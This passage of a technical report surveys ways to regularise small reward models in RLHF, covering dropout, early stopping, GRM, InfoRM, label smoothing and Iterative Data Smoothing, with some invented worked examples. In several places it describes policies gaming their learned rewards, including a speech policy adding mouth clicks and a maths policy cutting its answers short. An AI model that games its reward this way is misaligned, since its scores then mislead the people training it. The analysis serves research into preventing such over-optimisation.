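Christiano and colleagues adjusted the coefficient $\lambda$, rather than fixing it in advance, to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. For each reward network, they held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons (about 37%) for validation. Each network trains on as many comparisons as the data set contains, drawn with replacement, and such a draw misses about $1/e$ of them, so the validation set probably consists of the comparisons the draw missed. With 700 comparisons, the validation set would contain about 258.

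The paper doesn't specify how much to change $\lambda$ at a time, so the example below doubles or halves it. The numbers are invented.

| Check | $\lambda$ | Training loss | Validation loss | Ratio | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.80 | Double $\lambda$ |
| Second | 0.002 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.44 | Leave it |
| Third, after new comparisons arrive | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.06 | Halve $\lambda$ |

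At the first check, the network fits its training pairs much better than the held-out ones. Doubling the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ makes it fit the training pairs worse and the held-out pairs slightly better. By the third check, the policy has changed and the comparisons cover more kinds of behaviour, so the old penalty prevents the network from fitting even its training data.

The range is wide enough to allow for the noise in small validation sets. If the losses on single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 258 pairs has a standard error of 0.03, or about 6% of a validation loss of 0.53. At the start of the robot experiments, when only a quarter of the comparisons had arrived, the standard error would be about twice as large.

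A reward model can have a ratio in the right range and still be poor. Losses of 0.50 and 0.65 give a ratio in this range, but 0.65 is barely better than the loss from scoring all outputs equally. The ratio also doesn't reflect errors on behaviour that the policy hasn't produced yet.

### Dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero on each training pass and scales up the rest to compensate. A network trained this way can't rely on a few units that happen to identify particular training pairs.

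Dropout also limits the scale of the scores. The two outputs in a pair normally get different random masks, which adds noise to the margin between their scores. Doubling the scores doubles both the margin and the noise. If the noise is roughly normal and the average margin is twice the noise's standard deviation, the ranking is reversed on 2.3% of passes at any scale. As long as some masks reverse the ranking, the loss on those passes grows with the scale and eventually raises the average loss.

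Dropout must be off when the reward model scores outputs for the policy. Otherwise the same output gets a different score each time, and best-of-n will favour outputs whose dropout mask happened to raise their score.

Christiano and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 in their Atari reward network. The network has four convolutional layers with 16 filters each, then a layer of 64 units and a single output. For frames of 84 by 84 pixels, it has about 64,000 weights if the convolutions use no padding, or about 12 weights per comparison when trained on 5,500 comparisons.

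This network had many chances to memorise its labels. It trained for 200 epochs before the policy started learning, then processed about one label for every ten steps the policy took. Over 50 million steps, that comes to roughly 900 passes per label on average. Training used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

### What the 2017 ablations can show

Christiano and colleagues tested each part of their method by removing it and retraining the policies. They used 700 synthetic comparisons and five runs per robot task, and 5,500 synthetic comparisons and three runs per Atari game.

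Despite its label, the "no regularization" arm removed only the L2 penalty and kept dropout. The appendix mentions dropout only for Atari, so it is unclear how much regularisation the robot networks had left. In both domains, the reward was still the average of several networks, which also reduces overfitting.

The results for this arm appear only as learning curves, and the discussion of the ablations doesn't cover it. The discussion focuses on the arm that collected all its comparisons at the start of training. That arm did badly, so regularising the network didn't make up for the lack of comparisons of the policy's current behaviour. In Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored, so rallies went on indefinitely.

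Two features of the set-up would hide a benefit from L2. The synthetic labels contained no mistakes, so the network had little to memorise wrongly. All the convolutional layers in the Atari network use batch normalisation, which rescales their outputs and cancels any shrinkage of their weights, so L2 could shrink the reward function only through the last two layers.

Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari before using them to train the policies. They chose 0.05 so they could keep the policy settings that worked with the real reward. Because of this rescaling, any effect of L2 on these policies must have come from changes in the relative rewards of different behaviours.

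This procedure is a sensible default for tiny control networks, but there is little direct evidence for it. The experiments don't separate the effect of L2 from that of dropout, and they don't include training on a few hundred comparisons from people who make mistakes, where regularisation should matter most.

### Early stopping

Early stopping means saving checkpoints during training and keeping the one that does best on held-out comparisons. It limits how far the weights can move from their starting values, so it also protects what a pretrained model has already learned.

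The choice of measure matters because held-out loss depends on the scale of the scores and accuracy does not. The numbers in the next table are also invented, and they assume that all margins at a checkpoint have the same size. The last column gives the held-out loss after dividing the scores by the constant that minimises it.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Size of the margins | Held-out loss | Loss after rescaling |
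|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 71% | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 73% | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 72% | 4.0 | 1.14 | 0.59 |

Early stopping selects epoch 1 if it is based on loss and epoch 3 if it is based on accuracy. Epoch 3 is better for best-of-n, but it is riskier with a KL penalty because its margins are almost four times as large as epoch 1's. Rescaling the scores before comparing checkpoints resolves most of this conflict. Dividing epoch 3's scores by 3 would make it the best checkpoint by both loss and accuracy.

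With only 258 held-out pairs, the lead of epoch 3 over epoch 2 in accuracy could easily be chance.

For language models, early stopping mostly means choosing between one epoch and two. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, held out 1% of their training pairs. With low-rank adapters, the validation loss levelled off during the second epoch and didn't improve in the third, so they trained for two epochs. When they trained all the weights, which makes overfitting more likely, they stopped after one. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, also trained for a single epoch to prevent overfitting. Neither team reports policies trained with earlier and later checkpoints of the same reward model, so the effect of the stopping point on the policy can only be inferred.

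### GRM: keeping the word-predicting layer

Early in training, the gradient that reaches the hidden states depends on the score layer's random initial weights, so it can distort features that pretraining had made useful. Yang and colleagues set out to prevent this. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the language model's original word-predicting layer next to the score layer, on top of the same hidden states, and trains both:

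$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{Bradley-Terry}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

They tried three versions of the text loss. Here, $\pi$ denotes the probabilities from the word-predicting layer and $\pi_0$ those of the original model. The preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$ are $y_+$ and $y_-$, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.1.

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_0(y_+|x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_0(y_-|x)}\right)$$

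$$L_{\text{no reference}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi(y_-|x)}\right), \qquad L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma\big(\tau\log\pi(y_+|x)\big)$$

The DPO (direct preference optimisation) version of the auxiliary loss makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the original model as the baseline. The second version drops the baseline to save memory. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) version only makes the preferred answer more probable, and uses the fewest computing resources.

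For answers of normal length, the SFT formula is almost the standard language-modelling loss multiplied by $\tau$. The log-probability of a whole answer is a large negative number, say −200. With $\tau = 0.1$, this becomes −20, and $-\log\sigma(-20)$ is almost exactly 20. The default $\alpha$ of 0.01 therefore amounts to a weight of 0.001 on the standard loss. In Yang and colleagues' own test, the standard loss worked about as well as theirs at a weight of 0.001 and less well at 0.005, so the simpler version is enough.

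Yang and colleagues derive the text losses by training the reward model against an adversary, a policy optimised for high scores under a KL penalty. For the best such policy, the derivation gives a term that raises the probability of the preferred answers, provided that their scores average zero. They then replace this policy, which the scores determine completely, with a separate word-predicting layer that shares only the hidden states. After that step, the text loss no longer limits what an adversary could gain, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

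Two side experiments suggest that the benefit comes from preserving the features. A penalty derived from the same argument but applied directly to the scores did not improve a model trained on 40,000 pairs, although this version left out a term that was hard to compute. Most of the gain remained when the word-predicting layer trained on ordinary web text, books and papers instead of the preferred answers.

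### GRM's accuracy on unfamiliar data

The main experiments used gemma-2b-it with low-rank adapters, trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly in held-out data from the same source and in two unfamiliar tests. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. In the frozen model, only a small network on top of fixed hidden states is trained.

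| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Plain Bradley-Terry | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Plain Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 40,000 | GRM, no reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
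| 40,000 | GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Plain Bradley-Terry | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM, SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, the model trained in full beat the frozen one on familiar data but scored almost four points lower on HHH-Alignment, which supports the idea of distorted features. GRM avoided that trade-off. On both unfamiliar tests, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs also beat the plain model trained on ten times as many, so the method looks most useful when labels are scarce.

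Results on RewardBench are less consistent. With 40,000 pairs, the plain model averaged 64.5, GRM with its default two-layer score network 66.8, and GRM with a single linear score layer 69.5. The linear model reached 77.0 on reasoning, but the default one reached 61.5, below the plain model's 64.8. Replacing the SFT loss with the no-reference loss in the linear model cut reasoning accuracy to 51.2 and the average to 61.7, also below the plain model. Yang and colleagues do not report the spread across seeds, so it is hard to tell how many of these differences would replicate.

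The plain baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Xie and colleagues tuned its learning rate and reached a RewardBench average of 72.3 with the same base model and 80,000 pairs from the same source, slightly above GRM's best average of 71.5, which used 400,000 pairs. The two teams filtered the data differently, so the comparison suggests only that GRM's reported gain may be overstated.

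Yang and colleagues' defaults for $\alpha$ are a reasonable start, at 0.01 with the two-layer score network and 0.001 with the linear one. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was lower when $\alpha$ was 0 or 0.1 than at values in between. The word-predicting layer adds some computation during training but can be dropped afterwards, so scoring takes about as much computation as with a plain model.

### GRM's effect on policies

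For the policy experiments, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 20,000 pairs, and reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters were trained on those labels. In the best-of-n test, each reward model chose among up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold scores of some baselines levelled off or fell beyond a KL divergence of 4 (about 150 answers), while GRM's kept rising. GRM's advantage was larger with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, which is above the small range. At that size, its selections reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the plain model's.

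The researchers then trained gemma-2b-it by PPO for one epoch against each reward model. With the baselines, the gold score began to fall early in training while the reward model's own score kept rising, whereas with GRM both scores rose together. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts. With the 2-billion-parameter reward models, the GRM policy won 68 comparisons and the plain one won 27, with 5 ties. That margin is too large to be chance in the judging, but it comes from only one pair of trained policies.

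GRM also limited over-optimisation when a random 25% of the labels were flipped. Its gold score peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards, while most baselines over-optimised more severely than with clean labels.

All the PPO runs used a KL coefficient of zero, so differences in the scale of the scores can't have affected the results by changing the strength of a KL penalty. But leaving out the penalty also made the test as hard as possible for the plain reward model. Most practitioners would use one, and these experiments don't show how much of GRM's advantage would remain if it were well chosen. All the results come from the team that proposed GRM, and the smallest model they tested had 2 billion parameters. GRM doesn't apply directly to control networks, because they have no word-predicting layer to keep.

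### InfoRM: a noisy bottleneck

Miao and colleagues try to stop irrelevant information from reaching the score at all. Their method, InfoRM, puts a short, noisy vector $S$ between the hidden state and the score. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, the objective is to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text and $Y$ the label. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\lambda$, but here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient of the policy.) The first term rewards $S$ for predicting the label, and the second charges for everything else that $S$ reveals about the text.

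Neither quantity can be computed exactly, so the method uses a bound. For each text, a linear layer on the hidden state outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ for each entry of $S$. Training draws a random value for each entry from that normal distribution, and a small network turns the vector into a score. The loss for a pair is the Bradley-Terry loss plus, for each of the two texts,

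$$\lambda \sum_k \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_k^2 + s_k^2 - 1 - \log s_k^2\right)$$

An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has no penalty and carries no information, because it is the same noise for every text. An entry with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 1 for one kind of text and −1 for the other distinguishes them fairly reliably, with a penalty of 0.82 per text. At $\lambda = 0.1$, that adds 0.16 to the loss for the pair. A model that can't distinguish the texts has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69, so the total loss would be higher with five or more such entries than with none, however long the vector is.

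The bottleneck works like dropout, except that the network learns how much noise to apply to each entry. But it removes only information that doesn't help predict the training labels. If longer answers win more often in the data, length helps predict the labels, so the objective favours keeping it even if it is spurious. Miao and colleagues nevertheless found that policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained on a plain reward model. One explanation is that length adds little once the bottleneck carries a better indicator of quality.

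### InfoRM's effect on policies

The simulated experiments are unusually relevant to small reward models, because theirs had only 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, and one version of the data had 25% of the labels flipped. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained by PPO. With the plain 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the reward model's score rose, and label noise made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, whether or not the labels were noisy. Miao and colleagues report that switching to InfoRM raised the final gold score more than enlarging the plain reward model did.

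The InfoRM paper also tests the plain model with a KL penalty, which makes its comparison fairer than GRM's. The penalty helped up to a coefficient of 0.001 and hurt beyond it, and InfoRM stayed ahead at every value tested. The results are given as plots, so it is hard to state exactly how large InfoRM's advantage is at 70 million parameters.

The experiments with human preference data used reward models and policies with 7 billion parameters, which is above the range this report treats as small. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The baseline policy was trained with a plain reward model, using the KL coefficient at which the policy did best against InfoRM.

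| Test prompts | InfoRM wins | Ties | InfoRM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 49.0% | 31.5% | 19.5% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 44.3% | 44.2% | 11.4% |
| AlpacaFarm (unfamiliar instructions) | 38.5% | 35.2% | 26.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 68.6% | 21.5% | 9.8% |

Despite this difference, the two reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar comparisons. The plain model scored 73.6% on helpfulness and 72.3% on harmlessness, while InfoRM scored 73.7% and 72.7%. Someone choosing a regulariser by held-out accuracy would therefore have had little reason to use InfoRM.

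Miao and colleagues also use the bottleneck to decide when to stop training the policy. They group the policy's answers into clusters in the space of $S$, measure how far each cluster's centre is from the nearest answer of the starting model, and add up the distances weighted by cluster size. Training stops if this index changes from one evaluation to the next by more than ten times its average change so far, so a slow drift would not trigger the rule. In one run with a plain reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as the policy began to produce outlying answers, most of which GPT-4 classed as over-optimised. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures distance relative to the spread of the starting model's answers and penalises the policy for moving away from them during training.

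Miao and colleagues got the best policies on the harmlessness data with a vector of 128 entries and $\lambda = 0.1$. Each is the largest candidate they list, so the true optimum may be higher, and it may differ for other tasks.

An outside retest suggests that it does. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which proposes a rival method, ran InfoRM at these recommended settings and found a severe drop in performance when training policies on mathematics. As PPO went on, the policy often cut its solutions short and left out the box for the final answer, so the grading program had no answer to mark. The measured accuracy therefore probably fell further than the policy's mathematical ability did.

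A bottleneck that was too tight would explain the failure. When nearly all the answers in the training pairs are complete and correctly formatted, completeness rarely decides a comparison, and the network reduces the penalty by ignoring completeness. The shorter answers that looked like an improvement in dialogue may have had the same cause. Anyone using InfoRM on a new task should try smaller values of $\lambda$ and read some of the policy's outputs during training, since held-out accuracy is unlikely to reveal the problem.

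## Training on few and noisy labels

Weight decay, dropout and early stopping treat right and wrong labels alike. Other methods change how much the network learns from each label, fix labels that look wrong, or create extra training pairs from the few available.

### How wrong and near-tied labels do harm

The Bradley-Terry loss is steepest for pairs that the network ranks against their labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the network has learned the true preferences, with margins of size 4. The slope of the loss is then 0.018 for each correctly labelled pair and 0.98 for each wrongly labelled one. Even though only one label in ten is wrong, the slopes for the wrongly labelled pairs add up to six times the total for the rest. From then on, a network with spare capacity lowers its loss mainly by memorising the errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*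 (2026) makes a similar argument for errors that are more likely on some examples than on others.

Near ties cause a milder version of the same problem. If 55% of people prefer A to B, the correct margin is only 0.2, but a flexible network trained on a single, nearly random label for that pair will keep widening the margin in favour of whichever response was labelled better.

Even a few labelling errors can matter in control tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) used noisy comparisons to learn costs, which are scores for unsafe behaviour. In a robot navigation task, the distance between the costs learned by a Bradley-Terry baseline and the true costs rose from 42.7 with clean labels to 53.4 at 5% noise and 79.6 at 30%. The paper's own method had a much smaller distance with clean labels, 16.8, but a slightly larger one than the baseline at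 30% noise.

Large data sets of text comparisons tolerate more label noise. When Afsharrad and colleagues made half the labels random for their 8-billion-parameter model (above the small range), average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84% to 76%. Aouad and colleagues trained on 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% were wrong, and their results still followed the trend their theory predicted, though less tightly. They suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out. Their errors were also fairly harmless, because they drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which puts most of the errors on near ties.

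Human labelling errors aren't always random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons for a simulated robot hand holding a pen, and found that 60% of the labels in one data set and 55% in another contradicted the task's real reward. Random labels would contradict it about 50% of the time. The people were probably judging something that the reward doesn't measure, and a correction for random mistakes can't fix that.

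### Label smoothing and random answers

Label smoothing gives the labelled winner a target probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, where $\varepsilon$ is an assumed error rate. For a margin $m$ in favour of the labelled winner, the loss is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m) = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \varepsilon m$$

The right-hand form is the plain loss plus a charge of $\varepsilon$ for every unit of margin. The slope is $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero at

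$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best margin is log 19, or 2.94, and widening it further raises the loss.

Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so the probability of the observed label and the loss are

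$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(m) + 0.05, \qquad L_{\text{random}} = -\log\big(0.9\,\sigma(m) + 0.05\big)$$

This loss cannot exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0, however badly the network ranks the pair. But it keeps falling as the margin grows, so it does not limit the margin of a pair whose labels all agree.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 10% random answers. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin down.

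| Margin in favour of the labelled winner | Plain Bradley-Terry | Label smoothing | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.032 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | −0.050 | 0.0003 |

Label smoothing stops margins from growing but barely reduces the gradient from a label that contradicts the network's prediction. The random-answer loss nearly removes that gradient but does not stop large margins from growing. In the example with 10% wrong labels and margins of 4, the random-answer loss reduces the total gradient from the wrong labels from six times that of the right labels to 1.6 times.

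Smoothing and the random-answer loss also give different margins when people have labelled the same pair many times. If 90% prefer A, the plain loss fits the margin of 2.20 worked out earlier. The random-answer loss attributes part of the disagreement to carelessness, so its margin satisfies $0.9\,\sigma(m) + 0.05 = 0.9$, which gives $\sigma(m) = 0.944$ and $m = 2.83$. Smoothing adds uncertainty to labels that already reflect disagreement, so its target falls to $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$ and its margin to 1.82. On such pairs, switching from smoothing to the random-answer loss would therefore affect a policy like cutting the KL coefficient by about a third.

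Label smoothing limits the scale of the scores, while the random-answer loss limits the influence of mistaken labels. Using the random-answer loss on single labels therefore requires another limit on the scale, such as the weight decay and normalisation that Christiano and colleagues applied. This loss can also slow the correction of the network's own errors. If the policy finds a new behaviour and the network wrongly scores it 8 higher than the alternative, a correct label has less than a hundredth of its usual influence.

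A third correction tries to remove the effect of errors exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes it for direct preference optimisation, but the algebra is the same for a reward model. If a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(m) - \varepsilon L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

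where $L$ is the plain loss. Smoothing charges for margin, whereas this correction pays for it. For the pair that 90% of people prefer, it gives the same margin as the random-answer loss, 2.83. On a single label, however, the loss falls without any lower limit as the margin grows, so a network that can memorise its data has even more reason to inflate its scores. According to the textbook, flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation.

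Symmetric losses, such as $\ell(m) = \sigma(-m)$, are those for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is constant, and they don't require knowing the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies them to preferences. Uniform flipping turns the average loss into $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)$ plus a constant, so the best ranking stays the same. But the size of the margin no longer shows how strongly people prefer A, because the average of $\sigma(-m)$ keeps falling as the margin grows, even when only 60% of people prefer A.

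Results with label smoothing are mixed. It lowered average accuracy in Xie and colleagues' experiments. *GRAM* (2025), which trains a language model to predict the label of the better answer, describes smoothing as often unhelpful for language models but critical for its own reward models.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

A fixed smoothing rate softens every label equally. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao instead use the network's own predictions to soften some labels more than others. They wanted to explain why reward models' test loss often rises after one pass over the data.

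Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, so A should beat B or C 73% of the time. The data compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the margin between A and B, with a standard error of about 0.07. C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the plain loss pushes C's score above A's without limit, and a policy that maximises the learned reward will choose C.

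Stopping training early avoids this. If all scores start equal, one gradient step on the whole data set gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose A wins 730 of its 1,000 comparisons with B and loses its only comparison with C. The differences are 459 for A, 1 for C and −460 for B, so A still comes first. Further training would let C overtake it. But counting net wins favours answers that appear often. An answer that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, a difference of 200, would outrank one that wins 90 of 100, a difference of 80.

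Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) tries to keep this protection while training for longer. Each label $y$ starts at 1 for the answer that the annotator preferred. An epoch then has two steps:

1. Train the network on the current labels, using the cross-entropy loss, which works with labels between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the network's probability $p$ for each labelled winner and replace $y$ with $(1-\gamma)y + \gamma p$.

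Zhu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.7$ for their neural networks (they write $\beta$ for it). If the network gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.95 after the first epoch, the label moves only from 1 to 0.965. At a probability of 0.6 it moves to 0.72, and at 0.2 to 0.44, which favours the other answer. A label flips after one epoch if this probability is below about 0.29, so a network whose early predictions are wrong could discard correct labels. To guard against such bad updates, Zhu and colleagues restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch.

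The paper proves that this process comes to rest only when all scores are equal and all labels are one half, which would mean that IDS eventually erases what it has learned. But the algorithm as printed can come to rest at any scores, because once every label equals the network's own probability, the loss has zero slope and the labels stop changing. The result differs because, in the proof, the label for a comparison that went against the majority moves towards the opposite of the network's prediction.

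For a pair on its own, with a freely adjustable score for each answer and small steps, the printed update rules lead to a resting margin of

$$m = K\,\big(q - \sigma(m)\big)$$

where $q$ is the share of comparisons that A won and $K$ is the speed at which the comparisons move the margin, relative to the speed at which the labels change. More comparisons mean a larger $K$. If A won every time, the margin stops at 0.4 for $K=1$, 1.6 for $K=10$ and 3.4 for $K=100$, exactly as under a squared-score penalty with weight $1/K$. If A won 73% of the time and $K$ is 1,000, the margin is 0.99, almost the true value. So in this simple case IDS acts like a score penalty that is strong for rare comparisons and weak for frequent ones.

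In real text data almost every pair occurs only once, so a "frequent" pair has to mean one with many similar pairs in the training data. The theory doesn't cover this case, so the experiments with neural networks matter more. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, relabelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. The models began to overfit after one or two epochs with the plain loss, whereas with IDS the test loss kept falling until it levelled off.

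For each method, they then used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss to train a 125-million-parameter policy by PPO. The policy trained against the plain reward model over-optimised within a few thousand steps, while the gold reward of the policy trained against the IDS model kept growing. On a second data set, of Reddit summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed little in loss or accuracy, but the gold rewards of the policies still differed considerably.

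IDS is one of the more relevant methods here because these networks are small, but the paper gives the results only as plots and compares the neural reward models only with plain training. Smoothing the labels at a fixed rate would also have limited the margins and might have produced some of the same gain. Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping the original labels and giving doubtful pairs less weight. The true rewards are a stationary point of that version, but it overfitted and did worse in their preliminary experiments.

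### Measuring the strength of each preference

IDS checks each label against the predictions of one network, which may be wrong by chance. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) instead trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and measured preference strength by their average margin on each pair. A negative strength means that the ten models on average favoured the rejected answer even though they had trained on the label. The models had 7 billion parameters, well above the small range.

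This test works only if the models haven't memorised the labels. A small control network trained for a hundred epochs may fit every label, right or wrong. In that case, splitting the comparisons into parts and scoring each part with networks trained on the others would be safer.

The researchers sorted the pairs by strength and trained new reward models on separate slices. Training on the weakest fifth, which had negative strengths, made validation performance worse. The next fifth, with strengths near zero, gave an accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing. Stronger pairs were much more useful, although the strongest tenth was not the best training set on its own.

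The result for the weakest fifth follows partly from the method. These labels contradict what ten models learned from the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them will learn the reverse. Some of them may be honest judgements about an unusual kind of prompt, and flipping those would replace a minority preference with the majority's.

The team tried three remedies. They flipped the labels of doubtful pairs, smoothed them, or subtracted the pair's strength $s$ from its margin:

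$$L = -\log\sigma(m - s)$$

The printed formula puts $s$ outside the sigmoid, which would require the logarithm of a negative number whenever $s$ exceeds 1, so the version above must be the intended one. At a margin of zero, the loss gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.88 for a pair with strength 2 and only 0.12 for a pair with strength −2. The adaptive margin therefore gives doubtful labels less weight and also widens the margins of clear ones. Because of the wider margins, $\beta$ needs to be chosen again for policy training.

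Flipping and smoothing both helped with the doubtful pairs, and smoothing also reduced overfitting on the strongest ones. The adaptive margin helped almost everywhere. To test the policies, the researchers ran PPO without a KL penalty, as Yang and colleagues did for GRM. Training was more stable with the corrected reward models than with the plain one. The policies improved clearly on prompts that invite harmful answers, but less on ordinary requests for help. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, a later paper by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, also links noisy labels to unstable reward-model training.

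This kind of filtering can improve a reward model without raising its accuracy on an ordinary validation set, because the held-out labels contain the same errors. If 15% of those labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 85%, and a model that has learned the annotators' systematic mistakes scores higher. A few hundred carefully relabelled pairs would make a better test.

### Extra labels for control tasks

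Discarding a fifth of the comparisons is a serious loss when there are only a few hundred comparisons of robot clips. *SURF* (2022) instead gets more training pairs from the same human effort in two ways.

Data augmentation makes altered copies of labelled clips. SURF crops both clips in a pair to the same shorter length and keeps the label. For example, two 60-step clips could become two 50-step clips, one starting at step 3 and the other at step 8. The lengths must stay equal so that any constant offset in the per-step scores still cancels when the clips are compared. Small crops are fairly safe, but a crop that removes the moment that decided the label, such as a robot falling over, will leave the pair with a wrong label.

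SURF also uses unlabelled clips, which are freely available because the policy produces them constantly. The reward network predicts which of two such clips a person would prefer. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, the prediction becomes a pseudo-label, and the network trains on it as if a person had given it. On simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, SURF reports better policies from the same number of comparisons.

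How many pairs pass the confidence threshold depends on the scale of the scores. A confidence of 0.99 requires a margin of 4.6, so if a network's scores double, it accepts every pair whose margin was previously above 2.3, even though its ranking is no better. Training on those pseudo-labels widens the margins again. Label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ has the opposite effect. It holds margins near 2.94, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95, so few pairs would pass a threshold of 0.99, and the threshold and smoothing rate therefore have to be chosen together.

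Pseudo-labels also repeat any mistakes the network has learned from human labels. *RIME* (2024) addresses noise in those human labels. It builds on PEBBLE, a method in which the agent first explores without human feedback, earning an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME also trains the reward network on this artificial reward, so the network doesn't start from random weights when the first human labels arrive. After that, it keeps labels that roughly agree with the network's predictions, flips those that contradict them very strongly, and leaves out the rest.

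The disagreement is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the label. It is 0.1 for a label with probability 0.9 and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001. A cautious threshold for flipping labels matters most early in training, when the network has learned little.

Such methods assume that mistakes look unusual to the network. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using simulated annotators whose errors depended on the content of the clips, for example on how similar two clips were. In most of these settings, a method with no correction for noise did better than the leading noise-robust method. One likely reason is that the network learns consistent mistakes as if they were preferences, which makes the correct labels look like outliers. Li and colleagues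 also found that language models' labelling errors resemble this kind of noise, so filtering their labels by disagreement is risky.

### A speech model with three regularisers

*RRPO* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) combined several of these ideas on a small set of human labels to make a text-to-speech model express emotions more convincingly. The reward model was a classifier that recognises emotions in speech, so its labels were categories, not preferences. The policy was trained with DiffRO, which passes gradients directly back through the reward model and so makes it easy for the policy to find the reward model's weak points. With the ordinary reward model, the policy learned to raise its reward by adding mouth clicks and harsh consonants.

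The team fine-tuned the reward model on 10,000 Mandarin clips by one speaker, each labelled with one of five emotions. They used label smoothing of 0.1, so the correct emotion had a target of 0.92 and each of the others 0.02. They also used a form of mixup, which lays a piece of one clip over another and divides the loss between the two clips' labels according to the length and loudness of the added piece. Mixup discourages abrupt changes in the reward between similar sounds.

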